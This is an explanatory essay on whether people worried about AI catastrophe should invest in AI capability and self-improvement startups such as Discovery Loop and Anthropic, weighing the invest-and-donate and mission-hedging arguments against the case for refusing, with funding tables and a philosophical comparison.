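# The ethics of AI capability startups and of the safety-minded investors who fund them

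## The companies, their backers and the terms of the dispute

An AI capability startup is a young company whose main product or research makes AI systems more capable, whatever other aims it states. Investors have put billions of dollars into such companies since 2025, and a few of them have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One large recent example is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded with three long-time Google colleagues in August 2026. It closed its first funding round, of $1.2 billion, on 2 December, when it had a team of 43 people. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reported that the company had already run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) work on the company's own models and infrastructure. He also thanked more than 200 individual investors,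 including Geoffrey Hinton.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, and that May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2024) reported that he had since backed CuspAI, a startup that uses AI to design materials that capture carbon dioxide. Discovery Loop, by contrast, will first apply its AI to developing AI itself. *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop* (Jacobs) reprints the launch statement, in which Dean said that the company would begin with machine-learning research and be its own first customer.

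A safety-minded investor believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People who share this worry disagree about whether such an investor may fund a company that tries to bring advanced AI sooner. Some think it is permissible because the company will find money anyway and the returns can pay for safety research. This argument is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and a large source of money for AI safety work. Others refuse to invest because they think that their money, or the good name that comes with it, speeds up what they fear, and that later donations don't reliably undo this. Accelerationists think that faster AI progress is better, or at least permissible to promote, so they see no need to justify the investment.

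The dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. Dean called his funding round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than the company would take. If so, the counterfactual effect of any one cheque (the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it) may be close to zero. It is also unclear whether worried shareholders keep any say over what a company does, and how much danger a new company working on AI self-improvement adds when the big laboratories already use their models to build the next ones.

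### What "recursive self-improvement" covers

Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is then better at building AI. Companies differ on how much AI involvement the term requires. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that some developers count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that pursues the goal with full autonomy.

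Everybody who develops AI uses AI to do some of the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. At a higher level of automation, AI takes on whole tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could finish most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. The same month, OpenAI announced a "research intern" for well-defined jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. At the highest level, AI does the work without people. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described this as AI that designs its next version, which designs the one after. He stressed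 that the more of the work AI does, the less the pace depends on how fast humans can go. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI is moving toward full automation and might reach it by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest.

Three questions help place a system on the scale: who chooses what to try, who judges whether it worked and who decides that the change goes in. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, announced $110 million in November 2026 and describes its product as "self-improving AI" for businesses. Its software studies a customer's workflows and proposes changes to instructions, tools and sometimes the models themselves, but a person has to approve each change. This differs greatly from Aguirre's version, which has nearly the same name.

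Discovery Loop is harder to classify because its founder and its investor describe it differently. Radical Ventures' *Our investment in Discovery Loop* describes thousands of experiments running in parallel, from hypothesis to analysis, "all without human intervention". In an interview relayed by PYMNTS's *Google’s Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company* (2026), Dean spoke of "augmenting human scientists and engineers". The count of 5,000 loops does not resolve the difference, since one loop might retune the software that schedules jobs on a cluster while another might train a new model. Dean gave no breakdown of the loops and no measure of the gains. He also said that his team was at least ten times as productive per person as what he had seen elsewhere, on "various metrics". Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) pointed out that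 the company has not published those metrics.

The word "recursive" can also be read more strictly. In *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, an interviewee from Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that aims at the top of the scale, argued that nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement yet and that many people confuse it with "auto-research", in which an AI improves something other than itself. Discovery Loop's agents work on the company's models, but Dean did not say whether those models also drive the agents, so even a complete list of the 5,000 loops might not show recursion in this strict sense. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese survey of the sector from October, concluded that no company had yet made the full loop work.

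### How the money works

A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, often before it has a product. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms on which the others invest, and usually puts in one of the largest sums. The valuation is the price that the round implies for the whole company. A "post-money" valuation includes the new cash, so the new investors' share of the company is the amount they invested divided by that valuation. Unlike non-voting shares, voting shares give their owners a say in choosing directors and approving major decisions. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose.

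The term "seed round" used to suggest a small investment, but Thinking Machines Lab, launched by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised a $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, according to Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025). The company had no product at the time. Discovery Loop's round is in the same class.

Discovery Loop did not announce a valuation, so the share of the company that the $1.2 billion bought is unknown. Business Insider reported talks at around $10 billion in August and at $50 billion in September. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* and CNA's *AI startup Discovery Loop seeks around $50 billion valuation, Business Insider reports* both repeated the warning that the September terms could change. The $50 billion valuation may well have been for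 a further round. Together, the seed investors own 12% if they bought in at a post-money valuation of $10 billion, or 2.4% if it was $50 billion. Dean also did not say what voting rights the shares carry.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, and according to Mint, Dean said in a talk that the founders "might make decisions that are not in the company's financial interest" for the good of society. This has some value, but it is not a promise of caution. The aim Dean stated in December is to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster", so directors who weigh profit against that aim are weighing it against speed.

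### Who paid for what

Most of the figures below come from announcements by the companies and their backers, not from audited accounts. Anthropic (2021, 2022) announced its Series A and Series B. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) lists the company's backers but gives no sum. The figures for Mechanize's 2026 round come from Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) and from a news tracker, Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. For Recursive Superintelligence, the statement by co-lead investor GV, *Recursive Superintelligence*, agrees with The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The Mirendil figures come from Dina's *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026). Jeff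 Dean gave the figures for Discovery Loop, which Reuters repeated in CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

| Company and date | Sum and valuation | Backers with a clear public record of concern about AI catastrophe | Other named backers | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Series A, May 2021 | $124 million; valuation not announced | Jaan Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Eric Schmidt, James McClave | More capable, general and reliable AI, put to use in ways that benefit people |
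| Anthropic, Series B, 2022 | $580 million; valuation not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave | Infrastructure to study and improve the safety of large models |
| Mechanize, April 2025 | Not announced | None | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, Marcus Abramovitch | Training environments and data for "the full automation of the economy" |
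| Mechanize, April 2026 | $9.1 million at $500 million | Adam D'Angelo | Marco Mascorro, Devendra Chaplot | As in 2025, with software engineering first |
| Recursive Superintelligence, May 2026 | $650 million at $4.65 billion | None | GV and Greycroft (leads), Nvidia, AMD | AI that improves itself, as the fastest path to superintelligence |
| Mirendil, seed, June 2026 | $200 million at $1 billion | None | Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins (leads), Nvidia | AI that does an AI researcher's work, for sale to other organisations |
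| Discovery Loop, seed, December 2026 | $1.2 billion; valuation not announced | Geoffrey Hinton | Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures (leads), Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Alphabet; Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and other individuals | Automating machine learning, science and engineering |

The third column involves some judgement. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, all signed the 2023 extinction statement that Hinton signed. Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in fraud, counts because his foundation made AI risk one of its main causes. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Polaris Ventures according to the EA Forum, made grants on risks from new technology. Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, is hard to classify because he has spoken of existential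 risk from AI and has also pressed for America to build quickly. "None" means that no named backer is a clear case, though some of Discovery Loop's unnamed individual backers may well share Hinton's view. LeCun, in the same round, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years.

Anthropic belongs in the table for the same reason as the other companies. It called itself a safety company from the start, but its first announcement also promised more capable and more general systems, which is the criterion for a capability startup. It was also the only company here where safety-minded investors set the terms. They led both early rounds, which raised $704 million in total.

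Among the self-improvement startups of 2026, Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop raised $2.05 billion between them, and every lead investor was a venture fund. The largest of these startups get most of their money from venture funds, chip makers and one very large cloud company. Where they have a safety-minded investor at all, that investor is often a minority or symbolic backer. Discovery Loop has not published the split between funds and individuals, so its reliance on funds is an inference. But its 200 individual investors, who include Hinton, would have had to put in about $3 million each to supply even half of the round.

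The table also omits much of the field. Huxiu counted more than $3 billion raised by self-improvement companies in the six months to October, and more than $5 billion since the start of the year, and called its tally incomplete. The biggest item apart from Discovery Loop was a $1.1 billion seed round for Ineffable Intelligence, the company of David Silver, a central figure behind the Go program AlphaGo. The count includes Chinese startups, several of them backed by a Shanghai industry fund. Noeri raised its $110 million after the tally, from Menlo Ventures and other venture funds, with Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake as strategic investors.

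Several of the commercial backers have a reason to invest besides the hope of a return. Self-improvement research needs a lot of computing power, so startups spend much of the money they raise for it on chips and data centres. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reported that Recursive had committed about two-thirds of its $650 million to a single contract with Amazon's cloud business. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has invested in Recursive, Mirendil and Noeri. Alphabet, which owns GV, holds a stake in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing. Investors like these would probably want to invest in the next round whatever Hinton or Tallinn did.

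Founders as well as investors may be worried about the risks of AI. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the risks are real and that humanity will build the technology anyway. A founder with that view may have more influence over the work than an outside shareholder who shares it.

What investors get from owning shares in these companies can also change quickly. In August 2026 Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, three times the company's April valuation. In September IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal for the staff. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three founders, gave his employer as Google DeepMind from August. Anyone who had bought shares in Mechanize to steer it now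 owned part of a company whose chief executive worked elsewhere. An investor seeking returns would see the deal quite differently, and would also notice that Mirendil, valued at $1 billion in June, was in talks at a $5 billion valuation by October. Such gains are only on paper, and investors can't give them away until someone buys the shares.

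## The case for investing and giving the returns to safety work

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has summed up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gave three reasons in reply to people who ask why anyone who fears AI would invest in it. The first was that prominent AI founders raise money easily, so if he had stayed out, venture funds would probably have financed Anthropic from the start. He also said that the amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth, and that his giving is "more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster".

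If all three hold, the argument is strong. The company gets built on about the same schedule whoever owns the shares, so an investor's choice mostly decides who collects the gains. A venture fund returns them to its own investors, while a committed donor gives them to people working on AI safety. Refusing to invest therefore leaves AI as dangerous as it was and safety researchers with less money. Refusing also forgoes the most money when AI moves fast, which is the case safety-minded investors fear, because shares in AI companies tend to rise then.

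Tallinn does not claim to be certain of this. He thinks his critics have a fair point about what policy everyone in his position should follow, since a company that can easily raise a round without one safety-minded investor may find it harder without any of them. He finds it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to investors who shared its worries helped Anthropic recruit early on. He has also said he can't be sure whether the overall effect of his investing was good or bad, though a world in which he declined doesn't look obviously better to him. Wei Dai, a researcher who shares many of his fears, had the same opportunity and turned it down.

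Tallinn says Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed much the same policy. Moskovitz's own explanation is narrower. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, repeats a spokesperson's statement that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That answers the suspicion that they invested to get richer, but it doesn't show whether the investment itself did good. Jeff Clune defends his work at Recursive Superintelligence with a reason close to Tallinn's first. Taken alone, that reason would excuse any investor, including one who keeps every dollar, so Tallinn's argument also depends on giving the returns away.

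### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third reason is an example of mission hedging, or holding assets that gain value when one's cause most needs money. A donor who worries about climate change might hold oil shares, because if the world burns more oil than expected, both the share price and the need for climate work rise.

Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest for AI safety. She thinks there is a 30% chance that AI advances fast, and that in that world each dollar spent on safety does three times as much good as it would if AI advanced slowly. She can buy a share index that doubles in both worlds, or a stake in an AI company that returns 5.5 times her money in the fast world and half of it in the slow one. These figures are illustrative.

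| Asset | Fast AI (30%) | Slow AI (70%) | Expected money | Expected value to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | 32 |
| AI stake | $55 million | $5 million | $20 million | 53 |

Both assets are expected to double the money. For the AI stake, 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 2. The last column is in millions of slow-world dollars, with each fast-world dollar counted as three. The index comes to 0.3 × 3 × 20 + 0.7 × 20 = 32, and the AI stake to 0.3 × 3 × 55 + 0.7 × 5 = 53. So the AI stake does about two-thirds more good for the same expected amount of money.

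The assumption that carries this result is the weight of three. When two assets have the same expected return, and the safer one returns that amount in both worlds, the advantage of the AI stake per dollar invested is:

p × (w − 1) × (r − m)

If the stake and the index have the same expected return, m, the stake's advantage per dollar is p(w − 1)(r − m), where p is the chance of the fast world, w is how much more good a safety dollar does there, and r is the stake's return there. In the example, w is 3, so the advantage is 0.3 × 2 × 3.5 = 2.1 per dollar, or 21 on $10 million. If w is 1, there is no advantage, however well the AI company does. If w is one half, the index does more good, by 17 to 11.75. With w at 3, the stake would still match the index if it returned only about 3.2 times the donor's money in the fast world, which would lower its expected return to 1.3.

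There are reasons to think w is above one. Fast progress leaves less time to solve the same problems, so work that could have waited has to happen at once, and it may need a lot of expensive computing. But the boom that enriches this donor also enriches others who share her concern. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. If a good part of that went to safety, the field might run short of people and projects before it ran short of money, and an extra dollar would do less. This matters most for a donor who holds Anthropic shares, because she gets rich in the same worlds as Anthropic's founders and staff. Shares in a chip maker or a rival AI company would probably be a better hedge, since they could pay off when AI moves fast and Anthropic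 does badly.

The example also assumes that buying the stake doesn't make fast AI more likely. This is easy to accept when the donor buys shares from another holder, because the company gets none of her money, but harder to accept for a seed round. Since November 2026 anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares from other holders, so a donor who wants only the hedge can get it without funding a startup.

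An early round also offers the chance of a far larger return. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* estimates that those shares would have been worth about $37 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering, which is about 74 times the original investment.

### What donors have promised and what has arrived

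So far, there is little evidence of AI returns reaching safety work compared with the size of the promises. Tallinn's grants are the best-documented case. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose listed grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. According to EA Crux Project, a machine-compiled wiki and a weak source, he gave $51 million in 2024, 86% of it for AI safety, and the fund granted $34.33 million in 2025. Tallinn has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's list, so the $51 million figure may well be too low.

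When a critic asked why the fund had not given more, Tallinn pointed to the difficulty of selling his holdings and to the price of cryptocurrency, which suggests that much of the money came from assets other than AI shares. The grants should therefore not be treated as profits from Anthropic. They support his second reason, that he gives more when he has more to give, but they don't yet show that investing in AI companies paid for safety research.

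Moskovitz and Tuna are a similar case. They founded Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that KSL says has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* attributes most of the money to the couple's fortune, which Moskovitz made at Facebook. They moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit they have not named, so outsiders can't trace the shares to any particular grant. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, also machine-compiled, values those shares at $500 million.

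Anthropic's founders and employees have promised far larger sums. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth at about $37.8 billion. By November, KSL valued it at $112 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches their gifts of shares. The company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimates of the potential value of the employees' gifts, the match and a new company fund, using a share price of about $95 for the fund.

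| Source of the money | Estimated size | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Founders had sold $1.96 billion of shares, about 1.4% of their holdings |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Many could not sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match | $53 billion | Company had reserved more than 550 million shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | First commitment: $200 million to study AI's effect on workers |
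| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | $500 million (weak source) | Transferred to a nonprofit in 2025 |
| FTX's stake | $500 million when bought | Bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

FTX's stake in Anthropic shows how a promise to give investment returns to safety work can fail. Given his stated aims, Bankman-Fried seemed like a model of this kind of investor, but after the fraud at FTX, the bankruptcy estate sold the shares to raise money for itself. Transformer notes that Anthropic's staff, by contrast, earned their shares legitimately, so a fall in the share price would shrink their future gifts but wouldn't force charities to return past ones.

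UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* reports that the company describes the founders' pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. People who study philanthropy disagree about how much this matters. Benjamin Soskis, a historian at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little early on, but said he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

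Most of these promises also leave the choice of cause open. UA.News reports that TechCrunch's interviews suggest the employees' money will go mainly to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and the American treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will donate to a savings scheme for children. The Public Benefit Fund is part of Anthropic and has begun with the labour market. So nobody can yet say what share of the total will go to safety work. But even 5% of the founders' pledge would be $5.6 billion, nearly three times what Semafor says Coefficient Giving is on track to give to all of its causes in 2026.

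Some safety organisations would not accept this money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, to stay impartial. Transformer also thinks it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and similar campaigns to halt AI development will get little of the money, and that evaluation, technical research and moderate policy work will get more. Someone who thinks a pause is the most useful thing to fund should therefore value these pledges less than someone who favours technical research.

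### When holders can sell

Tallinn concedes that illiquidity, the difficulty of turning shares into cash, is a big constraint on his giving. He has said that if advanced AI is very close, his policy "does not work too well". In the fast world, the donor in the example above would need to sell about 58% of her AI stake in time for the money to be useful to do as well as she would with the index.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the offer price was $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and that existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares. Together, the founders' sales account for all 23.65 million, so Tallinn and the other early investors sold nothing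 in the offering.

Most other holders have signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set time after a listing. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that investors who own less than 0.5% of the company can start to sell on 15 December. A 0.5% stake is worth about $7.5 billion at the offer price. Larger holders, who may include Tallinn, must wait longer, and the founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days.

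According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which takes its numbers from the prospectus, employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February bring the total to about 1.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares that the lock-ups cover. Up to 1.7 billion more become available after the company's annual results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which uses an earlier version of the prospectus, lists another batch of up to 3 billion by mid-May 2027.

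Mint reports that after two early chances to sell, most employees must also fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Some have already been able to raise cash. In February 2026, according to Transformer, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Early investors can sometimes arrange private sales too, as FTX's estate did. But most of the pledged money won't be available before the spring of 2027, and most of the founders' money won't be available before November 2027.

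The value of the founders' pledge changes daily. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $82.79 on 25 November. Based on the number of shares implied by KSL's valuation, the pledge lost about $19 billion in less than a week, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed to charity in its history.

The longer delay comes before a company lists at all. Tallinn invested in May 2021, and small early investors could first sell in the public market more than five and a half years later. If Discovery Loop's seed investors wait as long, they will get their money in the summer of 2032, more than four years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Investors who expect AI to become dangerous before 2030 therefore can't rely on a seed stake to pay for the response, though those who expect the danger later can. Anthropic's early backers now look much better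 placed than they did when critics first raised the problem.

### Who owns the rest

Most AI equity belongs to people who have made no promise to give it to safety. Anthropic is about as favourable a case as one could find, and even it says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", which covers much more than AI safety. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, according to UNN, and the venture firm Menlo Ventures holds shares worth about $22.5 billion at the offer price, according to Entrepreneur. At companies with no clearly safety-minded backer, such as Recursive Superintelligence or Mirendil, almost none of the returns may reach safety researchers.

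Tallinn's policy can still be right despite this objection, because it concerns what one investor should do with one stake. If most buyers would keep the returns, it matters more that a donor gets the shares instead. Someone who put $1 million into Discovery Loop at a post-money valuation of $10 billion would own 0.01% of it. If the company ever reached Anthropic's valuation, that stake would be worth $150 million before dilution (the stake shrinks as the company issues new shares). If they had invested at a post-money valuation of $50 billion, it would be worth $30 million. Either would be a large sum for a safety organisation.

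At Anthropic, the other shareholders also bear some of the cost of the giving. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the giving as an expense that the company disclosed to prospective investors before the IPO. The company's fund and the shares reserved for matching come to about 8% of the stock. The matching shares carry no votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives their class the same economic rights as ordinary shares. Amazon and the venture funds therefore give up part of their claim on the company whether or not they care about the causes.

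The objection is stronger against the broader claim that founding capability companies is a good way to pay for safety. The money that makes the donors rich also pays for more capable AI. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in contractual obligations, mostly for computing capacity and equipment, which is about eight times what the founders have pledged to causes of all kinds. The safety-minded investors are right to count only their donations if this spending would have happened without them. But if their early money made even a small part of it happen sooner, their donations have a much larger effect to make up for.

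## The case for refusing to fund capability companies

The researcher Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round because, he says, he didn't want to add to the risk of human extinction. He recalls that the round valued the company at $1 billion. At its November 2026 listing price, the company was worth about 1,500 times as much, so a $100,000 investment could have grown to $150 million before dilution.

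He didn't think that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough, and he didn't want his name among the investors to suggest otherwise. He believed that the company had invited effective altruists and other people worried about AI to invest partly to get this kind of implicit endorsement. He also didn't want to take part personally in work that he thought made extinction more likely, and he expected that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. These reasons would apply even if another investor could have replaced his money.

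Dai considered whether Anthropic was inviting people like him to hold it to account. As he remembers the offer, small investors would have bought in through a special purpose vehicle, a shell company that pools many people's money into one holding. The vehicle's manager would have cast the votes, and Dai didn't know the manager as someone who worried much about AI. Anthropic said that startups commonly do this. Dai agrees, but he points out that such a vehicle can also pass the votes through to its investors.

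Dai first spoke publicly about his refusal in 2023, so outsiders can't check his reasons against anything he published in 2021. He says he had formed his view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from Amodei's private document "The Big Blob of Compute". He says he thought it would be bad manners to discuss it in public at the time.

Tallinn's concession that his critics have a fair point rests on functional decision theory, which holds that you should choose as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. He pointed to Dai's refusal as an example of this reasoning, but Dai rejects it. Dai says he is very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and he guesses that people's decisions are too loosely linked for one person's choice to determine anyone else's. He relies instead on common-sense ethics and on ordinary game theory, in which each person works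 out what their own choice will cause, given what others are likely to do. This makes his case easier to accept, since nobody has to adopt a disputed theory first, but it also means he can't count refusals by people he didn't influence among the effects of his own.

In the online discussion of Dai's decision, one participant told him that he could have invested and said publicly that it wasn't an endorsement. This person argued that the sum was too small to affect the company and that refusing on principle risked a "purity spiral". Another participant answered that early investors make much more difference than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people who cared about safety seemed to endorse it. This critic added that investors who criticise a company tend to lose their place in its later funding rounds, and that they lose money if they support regulation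 that lowers the share price. Neither side offered figures for its claims. Even the critic thought that at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice, but said that most had done nothing to counter these effects.

Refusing also has a drawback that Dai himself has described. People who are willing to do something he thinks wrong gain money and influence from it, and he can't match them without doing it too. If everyone who fears AI stays out, people who don't fear it will own the AI companies and have the most money to spend on AI policy.

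### What a whole community could have withheld

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, thinks the wider safety community should have refused as well. In an essay, he calls the researchers who went on to lead Anthropic "moderate accelerationists". He accepts that they worried about safety and tried to delay some releases, but he claims that their decisions sped AI up a great deal and that their safety reasons for those decisions were bad.

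Ellen's evidence starts at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Ellen argues that competitors learned what to do from this paper. To show that others would not soon have done it anyway, he relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. She reports that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but that Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also held back until then. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

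If this history is right, it weakens the claim that AI progress would have been just as fast without any particular group. But it is mostly evidence about a few researchers with rare skills and a very large computer, and much weaker evidence about the people who later bought shares in Anthropic.

Ellen thinks the safety community repeatedly backs a founder, loses trust in him and then backs another. Tallinn invested in DeepMind, which Google later bought. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and a funder close to effective altruism gave OpenAI a grant. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman, and the community gave them money, recruits and praise. Ellen thinks the community should instead have coordinated to prevent another such company from starting.

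He admits that his essay is a countercase, not a balanced analysis. He also told Tallinn that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture funds anyway, and that a boycott would have left the community with neither influence in the company nor profits from it. Given these concessions, his argument depends mainly on the recruits and the praise.

Tallinn replied that the founders might even have got a better price without him and Moskovitz. He thinks they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture funds' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, a boycott by such investors would have left Anthropic just as well funded and under more pressure to earn. But his explanation also implies that his money was not fully replaceable, because it gave the founders a freedom they valued and that other investors might not have offered.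 Tallinn had discussed the question with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent critics of AI development, around the time he invested, and he says the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee also disagreed with Ellen about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. But the employee had no time for a detailed answer and said some of the reasons were not public, so outsiders can't judge them.

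The employee did describe a personal safeguard, a written list of events that would be grounds for resigning. One is a severe or wilful breach of Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs, given its abilities. The list also rules out treating pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Another participant later asked what could count as a breach, since Anthropic had by then rewritten the framework. This is a fair challenge, because if a company can change a rule whenever it becomes too burdensome, an employee who has promised to resign over a breach may never have to.

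One reader objected that a boycott affects who builds AI more than when it gets built. If people who fear AI refuse to work on it, the companies will hire people who don't fear it, and a short delay may not be worth that. Whether it is worth it depends on how much influence worried employees have and how long the delay would be, and nobody in the exchange estimated either.

A boycott would also be harder now than in 2021. The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* reported that investor demand was high enough that the company's first round might reach $1 billion. Inc. Russia reports that Discovery Loop chose its small team after more than 400 interviews. The safety community could not keep companies like these from starting, but it could still persuade particular people to stay away, which would matter most for those a company can't easily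 replace.

### If someone else will do it anyway

Philosophers were arguing about replaceable wrongdoers long before AI companies existed. The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*, published in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, his health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older man tells him that refusing won't stop the research, because another candidate without his scruples will take the job and pursue the work with more zeal.

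Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so it seems to require George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out two objections Williams had to this reasoning. First, utilitarianism makes George responsible for what the other chemist would do, as if George were doing it himself. Second, it requires him to set aside the commitments his life is built on whenever someone else's plans make that useful, and Williams thought nobody could do this and keep their integrity.

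Dai's wish to have no personal part in dangerous work is close to George's. But integrity doesn't require every safety-minded investor to refuse. Tallinn could say that he has built his life on a commitment to preventing a catastrophe, and that he serves it by earning money and giving it away.

George can hold back the research by working slowly, but an investor with a small, non-voting stake can't slow anything down. Such an investor therefore lacks one of George's two reasons for taking the job. The other reason is money, which George needs for food and rent and the investor wants for future donations.

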